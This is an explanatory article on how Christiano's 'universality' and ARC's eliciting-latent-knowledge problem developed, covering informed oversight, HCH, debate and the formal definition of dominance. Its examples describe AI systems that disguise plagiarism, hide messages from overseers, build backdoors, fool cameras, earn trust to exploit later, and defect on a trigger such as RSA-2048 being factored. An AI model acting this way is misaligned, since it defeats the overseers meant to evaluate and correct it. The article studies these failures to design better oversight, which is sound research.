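# From universality to eliciting latent knowledge: how a research problem was restated, 2018 to 2021

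## What are universality and eliciting latent knowledge trying to solve?

Universality and eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) are research problems in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as their operators intend. Universality is the informal property that a question-answering system knows everything that any sufficiently simple computation knows. Paul Christiano described it in posts from about January 2019 and asked whether a team of humans with AI assistants could have it. ELK is the problem of training a model to answer questions using what it knows, even when humans cannot check the answers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, posed it in December 2021.

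Both problems start from a weakness in training AI systems on human judgement. A person scores the system's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If the person doesn't know a fact that would have changed their score, training favours outputs that look good to them, even when other outputs are better.

### The copied story

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrated the weakness with a machine that writes fiction. Engineers train it on many published novels, and a human overseer rates what it writes. The machine may be much less intelligent than the overseer by most measures, but it can still copy a book the overseer has never read and change enough words to defeat a text search. Anyone who compared the two books would quickly spot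 the copying.

The overseer's greater intelligence does not help much, because the machine can copy from a single book, while the overseer may have to search a whole library to catch it. The difference in effort is larger in a variant from MIRI's 2016 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, where the machine hides a secret message in its text. Hiding the message might take polynomial time (the work grows moderately with the length of the text), while finding it might take exponential time, which soon exceeds any computer's capacity. An overseer who could follow how the machine chose its words would not need to break a code to find the message.

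The fiction machine can learn to disguise a copied masterpiece without any wish to deceive, because training rewards whatever scores well, and a disguised masterpiece scores well. The word "knows" doesn't imply awareness either. Taylor and colleagues say that a system has beliefs about a domain if it can make predictions or answer questions about it. The fiction machine knows where its story came from in the limited sense that its output depends on the source book. Defining that sense for computations in general is much harder, and a good part of the work on universality went into trying to do so.

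Christiano calls the overseer's difficulty informed oversight, the problem of giving an overseer enough knowledge of how an AI system reached its output to judge that output. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of alignment research, gives a compact version in which a strong agent B oversees a weak agent A. A produces an output *y* and receives the reward B(*y*), but B cares about U(*y*), the output's true worth. If B(*y*) is an efficient estimate of U(*y*) relative to A, meaning roughly that nothing A knows would let it predict B's errors, then maximising the reward is equivalent, from A's position, to maximising the true worth.

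Invented numbers show how the copied story breaks this condition. An honest, middling story is worth 5, and the overseer gives it 5. The copied masterpiece is worth 0 as original work, but an overseer who doesn't know the book gives it 9. The machine has the information to predict this nine-point error, so the overseer's estimate is not efficient relative to the machine, and training on the reward selects the copy. An overseer who was no cleverer but knew the source would give the copy 0, and training would select the honest story.

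One early proposal, which Taylor and colleagues attribute to Christiano, was for a system to produce a report along with its output to help the overseer evaluate it. For a story, the report could list the books that the story refers to or copies from. Engineers would reward the report for being informative, even when it exposes plagiarism and so lowers the story's score. But somebody has to decide what a report may contain. A list of sources would reveal copying but not a message hidden in the story, and a report designed to cover both would still miss an offence that nobody foresaw. An overseer who cannot check a report also has no obvious way to reward honest reports over plausible ones, a problem that later became ELK's central concern.

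### Why safety has to be cheap

The overseer could reject any story if it does not understand how the story was made. Christiano described the drawback of this policy to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs an interview podcast. In his example, an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and backs it with an argument about physics that humans cannot follow. They can approve the design and see whether the results are good, or they can refuse it. If they always refuse such proposals, they permanently give up a large range of things the AI could have done for them.

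Christiano measures this loss against what he calls the unaligned benchmark, an ordinary AI system trained without safety measures. A safe alternative must roughly match its cost and performance. The version he described in March 2018 has three learned parts. The first predicts what the system will observe after each action, the second predicts how humans would score a sequence of actions and observations, and the third proposes promising actions. A search procedure like that of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, then looks through long sequences of these actions for the ones with the highest predicted scores. A fiction machine built this way would draft many stories and keep those that a typical overseer would rate highest, so copied masterpieces would do very well.

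Safe systems need to match this benchmark because of competition. Christiano argued that the further they fall short of it, the stronger the pressure on everyone to give up on aligned AI and accept the risk. A publisher that accepts only stories its staff can trace sentence by sentence will lose readers to one without that requirement. Taylor and colleagues had made the related point that if alignment techniques don't scale with intelligence, the gap widens between what people can do safely and what they can do efficiently.

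Training can stay competitive even if the overseer uses a lot of compute. If judging a story takes ten times as much compute as writing one, the developer can have the overseer judge fewer than one story in ten, and oversight will then use less compute than writing. This works only if training can succeed with so few scores. The argument doesn't extend to searching the whole library for every story, or to an overseer that has to be vastly larger than the system it judges.

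### Building a better overseer

Amplification is Christiano's method for making a stronger overseer out of a human and some AI assistants. The human breaks a question into parts and gives them to the assistants. Engineers then train a new assistant to imitate the whole process, so the human has better help in the next round. To check the suspicious story, the human might ask one assistant to list the plot turns, others to look for books with similar turns, and others to compare chapters, so that no participant has to have read everything. The method assumes that "how good is this output?" can be split into questions of manageable size. In 2018, researchers hoped this was true but had not yet tested it.

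HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the ideal that amplification approximates. Christiano defined it in January 2016 by imagining a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who consults a further copy, and so on, forming a tree of humans with no fixed limit on its size. Nobody can build HCH, but it lets researchers ask what such a tree could find out without also worrying about how well a machine imitates the humans in it. Christiano was unsure how much would carry over to practice. A version that replaces Hugh's perfect copies with a predictor's guesses cannot be more capable than the predictor, and his intuition was that it would probably be less capable.

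Debate spares the human most of the searching. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge. One maintains that the story is original, and the other produces the source book and points to the page. The judge only has to compare two passages, which is easy, but one of the debaters still has to find them. Christiano (2019), in *Towards formalizing universality*, therefore considered training the debaters together with the system under discussion and letting them share its weights (the numbers that make up a neural network) and activations (the numbers that make up its working state). A debater with that access might identify the source book from information inside the fiction machine.

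Whether any of these overseers is good enough depends on how far human reasoning can go. *Towards formalizing universality* opens by asking whether large enough teams of humans can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some kinds of reasoning work but are fundamentally beyond human understanding. The fiction machine gained its knowledge by being trained on thousands of novels. Even if the overseer has the same novels, a team working through them in explicit steps may not arrive at everything the machine learned.

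### Two answers

Universality addresses the problem by making the overseer know what the system knows. If the fiction machine knows, in any reasonable sense, that its story comes from a certain book, a universal overseer knows it too and scores the story accordingly.

ELK addresses this problem by making the system report what it knows. The overseer may know no more about the book than before, but when it asks whether the story is original, the system names the source, even though the overseer could not have detected a lie.

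Plagiarism is an easy example for both universality and ELK. Its stakes are lower than in the example Christiano used in the discussion below *Towards formalizing universality*, a computer design with a backdoor through which an attacker could seize the machine. If the backdoor would really work, an overseer that is universal with respect to the designing system knows about it. Humans also already have the concept of copying a book, so once the fiction machine's knowledge comes to light, it is easy to put into words. According to ARC, the core difficulty of ELK arises when this step is not easy, and lies in learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. This task is closely related to ontology identification (finding how the concepts in the AI's model correspond to human ones). ARC's report therefore uses a different example, an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and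 could fool the cameras.

### From the first posts to the report

Christiano's early essays are easy to misdate because the Alignment Forum, a website for this research, reposted a number of them in November 2018. He defined HCH on 29 January 2016. He also wrote about informed oversight that year, and Taylor and colleagues drew on that writing in their agenda. His essay on the unaligned benchmark first appeared on 11 March 2018. It leaves open, among other problems, whether amplification can be made good enough without significant overhead, which is close to the later question of universality.

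*Towards formalizing universality* had been published by 17 January 2019 and is one of five related posts. The other four apply the idea to informed oversight, guarantees about a system's worst behaviour, systems that plan with a learned model of the world, and harmful reasoning that could arise inside HCH. The posts drew little response, though Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher known for his work on models that acquire goals of their own in training, wrote a reply. In early 2020 Rohin Shah devoted a whole issue of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research that he edited, to universality. He admitted that he had not really understood the posts on a first reading. The application he believed in most was informed oversight.

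Later in 2020 Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher with a background in theoretical computer science, published a long explanation of the main post. He had found almost no debate or criticism of the idea on the forum, and the few comments mostly asked for clarification. He read Christiano as posing an open problem about understanding computations, with the formal definition as a partial attempt to solve it.

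ARC's report followed in December 2021. Christiano wrote it with Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy who had earlier written an introduction to amplification. ARC announced ELK as an open problem that it believed was central to alignment, and offered no solution. It described its main contribution as a range of possible approaches and a more precise account of why the problem seems difficult.

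## What does it mean for one system to know everything another computation knows?

To define universality, Christiano had to say what the overseer believes, what a system such as the fiction machine believes, and when the overseer's beliefs are at least as good as the system's. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he proposed ascription universality. An overseer has this property with respect to a computation if its stated beliefs dominate every set of beliefs that one can reasonably ascribe to that computation. He chose the awkward name partly to show that the definition was preliminary and partly to save better names for better definitions.

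### What the overseer believes

In this section, A is the overseer and C is the computation. A's beliefs are the answers it gives to questions. If someone asks A whether there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13) and it answers "probably", A believes there probably are.

This is a poor account of belief in general, as Christiano admits, because it would miss the beliefs of a liar or of a Spanish speaker questioned in English. As a test of an overseer, though, it errs on the safe side by giving A no credit for knowledge that it doesn't state. An overseer that has identified the source book but doesn't say so is no help to the person scoring the story.

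The questions and answers are in a fixed language L, which could be English with compound terms of any length. L may have no words for some questions, but their answers can still have consequences that L can express. A's statements about those consequences are indirect evidence of what A believes.

### What a computation believes

The same test could miss some of what C knows, because C may hide it or may not answer questions at all. Christiano therefore allows many ascription procedures, or rules for attributing beliefs to a computation. The simplest still asks C questions in some encoding, then either takes its answers at face value or infers which beliefs about unseen facts would explain them.

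We can also infer a system's beliefs from its behaviour. For example, we can give a chess program a position, see which move it plays, assume that it is trying to win, and infer what it must believe for the move to make sense. It might believe that Black wins a particular line of play, or that a pawn is worth three tempi (a tempo is a turn gained on the opponent), even if it contains no sentence stating that belief.

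Another procedure tests how C's output depends on the facts. In Christiano's example, C outputs 1 for the number 113327. If C would have output 0 had the number been composite, then C knows that 113327 is prime. A program that outputs 1 for every number doesn't know this, because it would have output 1 either way. But there is no coherent situation in which 113327 is composite. We can ask what a thermometer would have read on a colder day, but it is much less clear what a program would have done if arithmetic had been different. Christiano was not sure that anyone could make this kind of reasoning precise.

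Each procedure also applies to C under particular conditions, or to a part of C. For example, a bilingual system that answers differently in Spanish and English gets two sets of beliefs. If part of a program arranges data efficiently in memory, one can ascribe to that part beliefs about how the rest of the program will use the data.

Christiano required A to compete with the results of every reasonable procedure instead of selecting a correct one, because he did not want to claim that there is a single fact about what even a human "really" believes. For the chess program, these results include what it believes about chess if it is trying to win, and what it believes about people if it is trying to play like a human. Nobody has to carry out these procedures on a real system, since they only define what A would have to match.

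### Who does the hard work?

Without some limit, a procedure could ascribe knowledge to C that C lacks. For example, if C plays random chess moves, a procedure could run a strong chess engine on the position and ascribe the engine's verdict to C. A would then have to match the engine to oversee a program that knows nothing about chess. Christiano therefore requires that the ascription itself not do the "hard work". The chess procedure violates this restriction because the engine does all the work of evaluating the position. In the example of 113327, the work of testing the number happens inside C, and the procedure only has to recognise that work.

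The restriction doesn't need to exclude silly ascriptions of belief. A commenter on the post asked whether an algorithm that adds two numbers has a belief about the rules of addition, and whether a program that converts GIF images to JPEG has a belief about which format is better. Christiano replied that one could ascribe to the addition algorithm beliefs about addition, or about which operations will please God. A can easily beat fixed beliefs like these, because an observer has no reason to think them accurate. According to Christiano, C is hard to dominate only because it can do computation that makes its beliefs accurate.

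This still leaves "reasonable" undefined. Christiano called it the biggest source of informality in the post and relied on his examples to convey what he meant. *Universality and the "Filter"* (2021), written with Hubinger as mentor, adds a causal condition meant to exclude information unrelated to the computation's actions. This would rule out the random chess program example, since the strong engine's evaluation doesn't affect the random move.

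Another criterion might be predictive success, so that an ascription counts as reasonable when it helps to predict C. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, point out that if an agent behaves as if it has a certain belief, people can make reasonable predictions about what it will do in new situations. This criterion might not cover the knowledge that matters most for oversight, because a machine may hold information that has not yet affected its behaviour.

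### When one set of beliefs dominates another

Christiano wanted to compare what A and C know, but he had no definition of knowledge or justified belief. He instead compared sets of beliefs, each of which gives an estimate for every quantity.

One might want A's estimate to be more accurate for every quantity, but this is impossible to achieve. Someone who sees the barometer falling will sensibly raise their estimate of rain, and on some of those days it will stay dry. They have learned something true and have still moved further from the truth about that day's weather. Christiano therefore judges the two sets of beliefs from the position of an observer, who has beliefs of their own. One set, E₁, dominates another, E₂, for this observer if

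E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ. The symbols mean the following:

- X is the quantity in question, such as tomorrow's rainfall. "Bounded" means that it has a fixed upper and lower limit. For a yes-or-no fact, X is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no, so an estimate of X is a probability.
- E₁[X] is the estimate of X according to E₁.
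- E, without a number, is the observer's own expectation.
- Φ(E₁, E₂) is a piece of information about the two sets of beliefs, for example that E₁ puts X near 0.9 while E₂ puts it near 0.3. The vertical bar means "given".

The left side is the observer's best estimate of X after learning Φ. The right side is the observer's best estimate, also given Φ, of E₁'s estimate of X. If the two are always equal, E₁ epistemically dominates E₂, meaning that the observer adopts E₁'s estimate and learning more about E₂ would not change the observer's mind. This definition requires the observer to trust E₁ over their own prior opinion as well as over E₂, which is slightly more than Christiano had set out to define. He didn't consider this a serious defect, because universality already implies that trust.

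Christiano used "nice" to mean roughly that Φ is simple to define and "open in the product topology". E₁ and E₂ can be pictured as infinite tables of numbers. A property of these tables is open if, whenever it holds, approximate values of finitely many entries are enough to confirm it. For example, "E₁[X] lies between 0.89 and 0.91" is open, but "E₁[X] is exactly 0.9" is not.

The condition is there because X could be a fact about E₁ itself. Let X be the statement "E₁ gives X a probability below one half". An observer who learns the exact probability E₁ gives knows whether X is true, so their own probability is 1 or 0. E₁ cannot match this, because X is true if E₁ gives it probability 0 and false if E₁ gives it probability 1. An observer who learns only that E₁'s probability is very close to one half cannot tell whether it is below one half, and may then agree with E₁. Christiano thought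 some continuity condition was the minimum needed to avoid such paradoxes. He was not certain that his formula was exactly right, but thought it was at least roughly what he wanted.

### Why accuracy is not enough

An example shows how dominance differs from accuracy. Before seeing any evidence, the observer gives a yes-or-no fact X probability 0.5. E₁ comes from a signal that is right 90% of the time, and E₂ from one that is right 70% of the time. E₁ gives X probability 0.9 when its signal is "yes" and 0.1 when it is "no", while E₂ gives 0.7 and 0.3. E₁ is therefore more accurate.

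Suppose that E₂'s signal is a copy of E₁'s, sent over a faulty line that flips it a quarter of the time. E₂'s signal is right if E₁'s is right and the line doesn't flip it, or if E₁'s is wrong and the line does, so it is right with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70, as required. Once the observer knows that E₁ is at 0.9, they can learn from E₂'s report only whether the line flipped the copy, which is independent of X. The observer therefore stays at 0.9 whatever E₂ reports, and E₁ dominates.

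Now suppose that the two signals are independent, and that E₁'s is "yes" while E₂'s is "no". E₁'s signal alone makes the odds 9 to 1 in favour of X. E₂'s "no" is right 70% of the time, so the observer multiplies these odds by 3/7 and gets 27 to 7, a probability of about 0.79. E₁ still assigns X a probability of 0.9, so the formula fails, and E₁ does not dominate E₂ even though it is as accurate as before.

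| E₁ gives X | E₂ gives X | Observer's probability if E₂ is a noisy copy | Observer's probability if the signals are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

The difference also appears if the observer learns only E₂'s estimate. When that estimate is 0.7, the observer gives X probability 0.70 in both cases. If E₂ is a noisy copy, the observer expects E₁'s estimate to be 0.70 on average. If the signals are independent, they expect it to be only about 0.63, so the two sides of the formula are not equal.

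With independent signals, the observer always favors the same answer as E₁ and guesses right 90% of the time with or without E₂, so counting correct guesses would not reveal what E₁ lacks. But someone who will act only at 85% confidence should hold back when the signals disagree, and would wrongly go ahead if they relied on E₁'s estimate. E₁ could dominate by taking in the other signal and reporting 0.95 when the two agree and 0.79 when they disagree. Similarly, an excellent judge of originality can fall short of universality with respect to the fiction machine, because the machine's link to the source book is evidence that the judge's skill does not replace.

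Dominance also depends on how each set of beliefs came about. Two programs might give identical estimates, one because it did a lot of computation and the other because a programmer typed in a guess that happened to be right. An observer who sees how both programs work may trust only the computed estimates.

### A different overseer for each computation

No fixed overseer A can dominate every computation C, because some computation will always have more sophisticated beliefs. Christiano therefore uses a family of overseers A[C], whose strength depends on C. The family is ascription universal for an observer E and a language L if, for every C, the stated beliefs of A[C] dominate the beliefs that any reasonable procedure ascribes to C.

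He hoped that A[C] would need to be only slightly more powerful than C. His analogy is the universal Turing machine, a theoretical computer that can run any other computer's program with a modest slowdown. If A could follow C's reasoning without having to discover it, just as the universal machine runs a program without having to invent it, A might need little more power than C. One of his targets is that max-HCH with a budget of *kn* should dominate max-HCH with a budget of *n*, for some constant *k* greater than 1. Max-HCH is a version of HCH with a perfect search procedure in place of a limited one.

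The size of *k* matters a great deal if overseers themselves need oversight. An overseer for the overseer needs 1.21 times the original budget if *k* is 1.1, and 100 times if *k* is 10.

In the idealised version of universality, A[C] depends only on how complex C is, so the same overseer is used for every computation of that complexity. The overseer cannot see C, but it searches perfectly for arguments or advice. Christiano hoped, for example, that a debate with *n* rounds could dominate any fast computation with *n* − 1 alternations, including a debate with *n* − 1 rounds. An alternation is a switch between "there is a move" and "for every reply".

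HCH can also use perfect search without a debate. In Christiano's construction, HCH carries out two functions, which he calls Info and Answer. For each question, the search goes through all pieces of advice about as long as the description of C and picks the one that Info rates highest. Answer then uses that advice to respond to the question. If the question is whether the story is a copy, the best advice might be the title of the source book and a page number. No physical computer could do this search, since there are more strings of a hundred letters than atoms in the observable universe.

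The practical version uses C as a hint instead of relying on perfect search, so A[C] only has to dominate C. For example, debaters that share the fiction machine's weights and activations might also cite individual novels from its training data. A tree of humans might use interpretability tools, which extract information about what a neural network is computing.

Splitting the definition this way raises two research questions, whether the overseer would be universal if its search were perfect, and whether shared weights or interpretability can make up for an imperfect search. Christiano expected no practical version to be universal unless its idealised counterpart was, and he concentrated on the idealised case. He also thought none of his practical suggestions was plausibly universal without additional mechanisms. In 2019 ascription universality was therefore a goal that no system had met.

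### Is the observer's trust enough?

Dominance is relative to an observer, so A[C] could be universal for people who are wrong about it. Christiano accepted this. He thought it was not feasible to guarantee that A[C] really is better informed than C, and that people who worry about a bad outcome should be satisfied with a technique that removes their reasons for expecting one. If C plans to trick A[C], an observer for whom A[C] is universal does not expect the plan to work.

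A commenter asked whether "expect" here meant a probability above one half. Christiano meant something stronger, that C has no expected advantage over A in finding an attack. If C is attempting an attack and A can't tell, the attempt is no evidence that anything bad will happen. C can still get lucky, for instance by relying on an assumption that A considers silly but that turns out to be true. Someone could find such a lucky computation by searching through enough of them, so Christiano counted the search as part of C and required A to dominate the two together.

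The definition may also seem too easy to satisfy. If C uses a trick that the observer doesn't understand, the observer has no reason to trust the results, so A could apparently ignore them. Christiano replied with the example of a program that searches for a simple rule to label images, keeps one that works on a training set, and applies it to a new picture. The observer may not understand the rule, but its success on the training set is a good reason to trust it. If the rule works by detecting a curve that is typical of dogs, then C has a well-supported belief that the new picture contains this curve, and A has to know about the curve too. Most of machine learning has this form, so the definition is demanding in the important cases.

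### Facts that only the observer has

Another commenter imagined an observer who has just thought of a random number. If X is this number, the observer knows X and E₁ does not, so the formula fails however well informed E₁ is about everything else. The commenter suggested a weaker condition:

E[X | E₁[X]] = E[X | E₁[X], Φ(E₁, E₂)]

This condition requires only that an observer who knows E₁'s estimate doesn't change their view of X after learning more about E₁ and E₂. The observer doesn't have to adopt the estimate. The random number is no longer a problem, because the observer knows it throughout.

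Christiano agreed that it would be good to drop the requirement that E₁ know every fact the observer knows, but he showed that the new condition doesn't drop it. In his counterexample, the observer knows a bit Y, which is 0 or 1, and E₁ does not. E₁ and E₂ both know two hard-to-estimate quantities, Z₀ and Z₁, which the observer doesn't know. X equals Z₀ if Y is 0 and Z₁ if Y is 1.

Suppose Y is 1, so X is Z₁, and the fair coin flips Z₀ and Z₁ came up 0 and 1. E₁ doesn't know which flip X is, so it gives X a 0.5 probability of being 1. An observer who learns only this estimate can work out that the flips differ, but not which one came up 1, so they also say 0.5. If they then learn that E₁ puts Z₁ close to 1, they conclude that X is almost certainly 1. Because the extra information changed their view, the new condition fails too, even though E₁ was missing only the observer's private bit, Y.

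Christiano accepted the consequences of this limit for now. A debate he judged might be universal for him, but a debate Alice judged could not be, unless he believed that Alice knew everything he knew. Similarly, engineers at Google might conclude that their AI serves its users reasonably well while users with different beliefs disagree, which he compared to the situation with any other product the engineers build. He hoped that a better definition would not depend on the observer, probably by directly addressing what makes a belief justified, but he noted that philosophers had worked on very similar problems without making the kind of progress he needed.

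### The impoverished perspective

Christiano wanted to restrict each human in HCH to a small range of inputs, because he expected that humans who receive arbitrarily complicated inputs would sometimes behave badly. A person who sees only short messages can't use know-how that depends on reading a long document or looking at a detailed picture. A tree of such people therefore doesn't know everything that an unrestricted observer knows, so it can't be universal for that observer.

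It might still be universal for an observer with the same restrictions, whose epistemic perspective Christiano calls "impoverished". Someone then has to decide whether this observer's approval is good enough, and Christiano recognised that this risks begging the question. A commenter objected that people don't normally trust a less informed version of themselves over their present selves, and that Christiano had given no reason why they should in this case. The commenter thought a big part of the formal account was missing.

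Christiano answered with an example. Suppose someone convinces you that you would expect a certain AI to produce good outcomes if you knew little chemistry. He argued that you should be fairly happy with this. The AI might cause a chemical disaster that a chemist would have foreseen, but overall you shouldn't expect a safety problem. He added that a good definition would never lead to such a roundabout conclusion, and that a system universal only from an impoverished perspective "may or may not be OK". He expected to change the definition before anyone built such a system.

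The chemistry example works best when the missing knowledge has little to do with the danger. If the AI designs chemicals, the approval of someone who knows no chemistry is worth much less. Limiting a person to short inputs could remove the know-how they need to notice manipulation spread over a long text, which is one of the things an overseer is supposed to catch. Christiano's reply gives a reason to keep using the definition, but it does not supply what the commenter said was missing.

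### Can anyone read beliefs off behaviour?

One commenter, almost certainly the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong, objected to the whole idea of ascription. He said he had already shown that it is impossible in general to infer an agent's preferences from its outputs, even with a rule that favours simple explanations, and he thought beliefs had the same problem. For an agent that isn't perfectly rational, someone has to decide by hand which of its actions are mistakes, so the interpreter prescribes the agent's beliefs more than discovers them.

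Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, quotes a reader's summary of the result that simplicity cannot distinguish the pair (*p*, *R*) from (−*p*, −*R*), where *R* is what the agent wants and *p* is how it tries to get it. An agent that competently pursues a goal behaves exactly like one that wants the opposite and gets everything backwards. A chess program that moves its queen may be trying to win and believe the move is strong, or trying to lose and believe the move is weak. Armstrong concludes that an agent's preferences are an interpretation someone chooses to adopt, not a fact about the agent.

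Christiano's reply to the question about adding numbers also applies to this objection. He requires A to dominate the beliefs under every reasonable interpretation, and does not assume there is a fact about what a system believes. He therefore does not have to choose between the program that is trying to win and the one that is trying to lose.

Dominance also makes the choice of interpretation matter less. In the example with two signals, an E₂ that was wrong 70% of the time would be just as informative as one that was right 70% of the time, because an observer who knew this would reverse its reports. Likewise, the chess program's move is evidence about the position under either interpretation, and A has to take account of it. Armstrong's argument would defeat a definition that needed one true set of beliefs, but it is weaker against Christiano's. It does show how much Christiano's definition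 depends on the word "reasonable". A can miss something C knows if that word covers too little, but nothing can be universal if it covers too much.

### Dominating the training process

The choice of C matters as much as the choice of ascription procedures. Hubinger (2019), in *Nuances with ascription universality*, showed this with a machine that deceives its programmers. While it runs, one can ascribe to its hidden reasoning beliefs that its statements leave out. A lookup table that lists the machine's output for every possible input would be just as deceptive, but it does no reasoning. Someone who looks only for beliefs in the table's internal workings will find nothing hidden and may conclude that it is safe.

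Hubinger was concerned that some of the dangerous thinking could happen during training, leaving only its results in the finished model, even though nobody expects real AI systems to be enormous lookup tables. He thought this could realistically happen through distillation, where engineers train one system to reproduce the behaviour of another. If a powerful amplified system carries out the distillation, the resulting model could resemble the unsafe table. Similarly, if training stores finished stories in the fiction machine, the machine may hold no information about which novel each story came from, although the training process had that information when it selected the stories.

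Hubinger used a slightly different definition, in which a system is universal if its stated beliefs contain as much information as any other set of beliefs one could ascribe to it. In a comment, Christiano pointed out that his own definition compares the overseer with every other sufficiently simple computation, but he thought Hubinger's version was probably the better approach in the long run. He added that Geoffrey Irving was calling a similar property "belief closure" inside OpenAI.

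Christiano replied that the lookup table is easy to dominate, because all the thinking took place before it existed. The training process that produced it can be hard to dominate, and he said people should be interested in that process. His image-labelling program already includes such a process, since C there covers the search for a rule as well as the rule it finds.

Hubinger expected this requirement to cause trouble for anyone who wanted a practical guarantee about a real system, though he did not think it would be hard to write into the definition. Even if interpretability research made everything inside a finished model visible, the overseer might also need to see inside the training process that produced it. For a large model, that process consists of a vast number of small adjustments made in response to more data than any person could read.

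## What was universality supposed to make safe?

*Towards formalizing universality* leaves the case for universality to its companion posts, where Christiano explains why he thought the alignment of amplification largely depends on whether HCH is ascription universal. He had four uses for the property, beginning with informed oversight.

### Paying the right reward

The argument for informed oversight assumes that the overseer is universal with respect to the agent. U(*a*) is the true worth of an action *a*. As in the definition of dominance, E₁ stands for the overseer's beliefs and E for our expectation as observers.

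1. For each action, the overseer pays the reward r(*a*) = E₁[U(*a*)], which is its own estimate of what the action is worth.
2. The agent can take action *a*₁ or *a*₂, and it takes *a*₁. Training has taught it to take the better-paid action, so r(*a*₁) is greater than r(*a*₂).
3. Let X be the difference U(*a*₁) − U(*a*₂), and let Φ be what we have learned about the overseer's beliefs and the agent's, including the fact that r(*a*₁) is greater. Dominance gives E[X | Φ] = E[E₁[X] | Φ].
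4. The right side is positive, because the overseer expects more from *a*₁. The left side must then be positive too, so we also expect *a*₁ to be the better action, whatever we have heard about the agent's beliefs.

The fiction machine shows how this fails when the overseer is not universal. Suppose the machine can submit either an honest story worth 5 or a masterpiece worth 9 if original and 0 if copied. An overseer who thinks that one masterpiece in ten is a copy rewards it with 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the machine submits the masterpiece. Suppose we then learn that the machine has, on some reasonable ascription, a well-founded belief that it copied the text. We now expect the masterpiece to be worth 5 points less than the honest story, but the overseer's estimates still put it 3.1 points ahead, so the two sides of the formula differ. A universal overseer would have taken the machine's knowledge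 into account and given the copy almost no reward.

Arbital's version of the problem required an overseer whose errors the agent cannot predict. Universality implies this, and Shah found the application convincing even without the mathematics. The whole difficulty of informed oversight seemed to him to be that the overseer doesn't know everything the agent knows, which universality fixes directly.

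The overseer also doesn't have to understand everything about how the agent works. Christiano told a commenter that it needs to know which facts the model "knows". His example was linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Running a regression is much easier than finding a good line by hand, but he thought the result probably doesn't know anything its user doesn't. A universal overseer can also rely on an intuition simply because it has worked. If a mathematician like Ramanujan, who was famous for stating theorems without proofs, has an intuition that keeps turning out to be right, the overseer can trust it on the next theorem.

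Christiano thought the overseer has to do more when the same intuition also suggests facts that nobody can check. The overseer can still reason from the track record, but this record fits two hypotheses, that the process outputs true statements and that it does so only where someone can check. The commenter worried that the second might end up with a probability of almost 50%, far too high for a scheme that relies on many such judgements. Christiano asked where the 50% came from, and added that even if the second hypothesis is true, the result is catastrophic only if the process is working to push the system off course. A process might, for example, output true statements to earn trust that it will later exploit. Its past statements would not reveal this, so the overseer has to know what is going on inside the process.

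Rewarding only actions the overseer understands would not avoid these problems, because there is no separate class of opaque actions to penalise. Almost any action has some consequences that people understand and others that they don't.

The argument holds only if the agent always takes the action with the higher reward. This is a reasonable assumption about a well-trained agent in familiar situations, but it leaves out distribution shift, where the agent meets situations after training that differ from those in training. A universal overseer makes the rewards correct, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep choosing the higher-reward action in those new situations.

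### The agent that waits

Christiano had earlier said that AI built with roughly existing methods might be impossible to align, and that one of the most likely reasons was the difficulty of optimising worst-case performance. He distinguished benign failures, in which a system handles a new situation badly, from malign ones, in which it stays competent but works towards the wrong goal. Malign failures worried him more because a capable system could do a great deal of damage with a single bad decision.

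Shah illustrated the problem with a deliberately silly agent that behaves well until it sees that someone has factored RSA-2048. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two very large primes, which a security company published as a challenge. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is easy, but recovering the two primes from 3,233 takes some searching, and for a number as long as RSA-2048 the search is far beyond existing computers. The agent can therefore check the factors instantly if it ever sees them, but its trainers cannot produce them to test how it would behave.

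Universality with respect to this agent does not reveal that it is dangerous. During training the agent knows how to do its tasks, and the overseer knows everything the agent knows. But the agent also contains a rule that would make it turn on its operators under a condition that has never held. It can have this rule without planning anything or knowing what it will do. The overseer can therefore match all the agent's present beliefs without learning about its future behaviour.

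Hubinger's demand that the overseer also dominate the training process would help if some part of that process had worked out the plan and stored it in the agent, but less if training had arrived at the rule by accident. The rule doesn't affect any training score, so the process may contain no information about what the rule would do.

Christiano proposed adversarial training as a remedy. An adversary, which is another AI system, searches for inputs on which the agent behaves unacceptably, and engineers then train the agent to behave well on them. In its simplest form this fails on the waiting agent, because the adversary would have to factor RSA-2048 to demonstrate the problem. Christiano therefore wanted to let the adversary propose pseudo-inputs, which are descriptions of situations instead of complete inputs, such as "The agent sees that RSA-2048 has been factored". The adversary could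 then examine what the agent would do in that situation without having to factor the number.

The pseudo-inputs need limits. If the adversary could propose "the agent kills everyone", no agent would pass, since the description already contains the unacceptable behaviour. Engineers have to allow enough descriptions to cover every dangerous case, but not so many that an acceptable agent becomes impossible to train. The adversary also needs interpretability tools to find descriptions worth proposing. This part of the remedy comes closest to universality, because it requires looking inside the agent to find what its behaviour so far does not show.

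Shah had been sceptical of an earlier version of this plan because none of its three methods, adversarial training, interpretability and formal verification, seemed able to give a guarantee. He became much more optimistic once he saw how they were meant to fit together. The plan takes from verification the idea of pseudo-inputs, which makes the adversary's job easier, but it doesn't require a formal proof that the agent is beneficial. The adversary uses the interpretability tools and, unlike human researchers, can grow more capable along with the agent.

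He still thought a guarantee would be hard to get, since adversarial training has to remove every vulnerability. One hope is that it only has to find cases where the agent is deliberately working against people, and that these cases share a recognisable feature. Shah regarded this as an empirical question, but success in every observed case would not settle it, because an agent waiting for RSA-2048 to be factored would also succeed in those cases.

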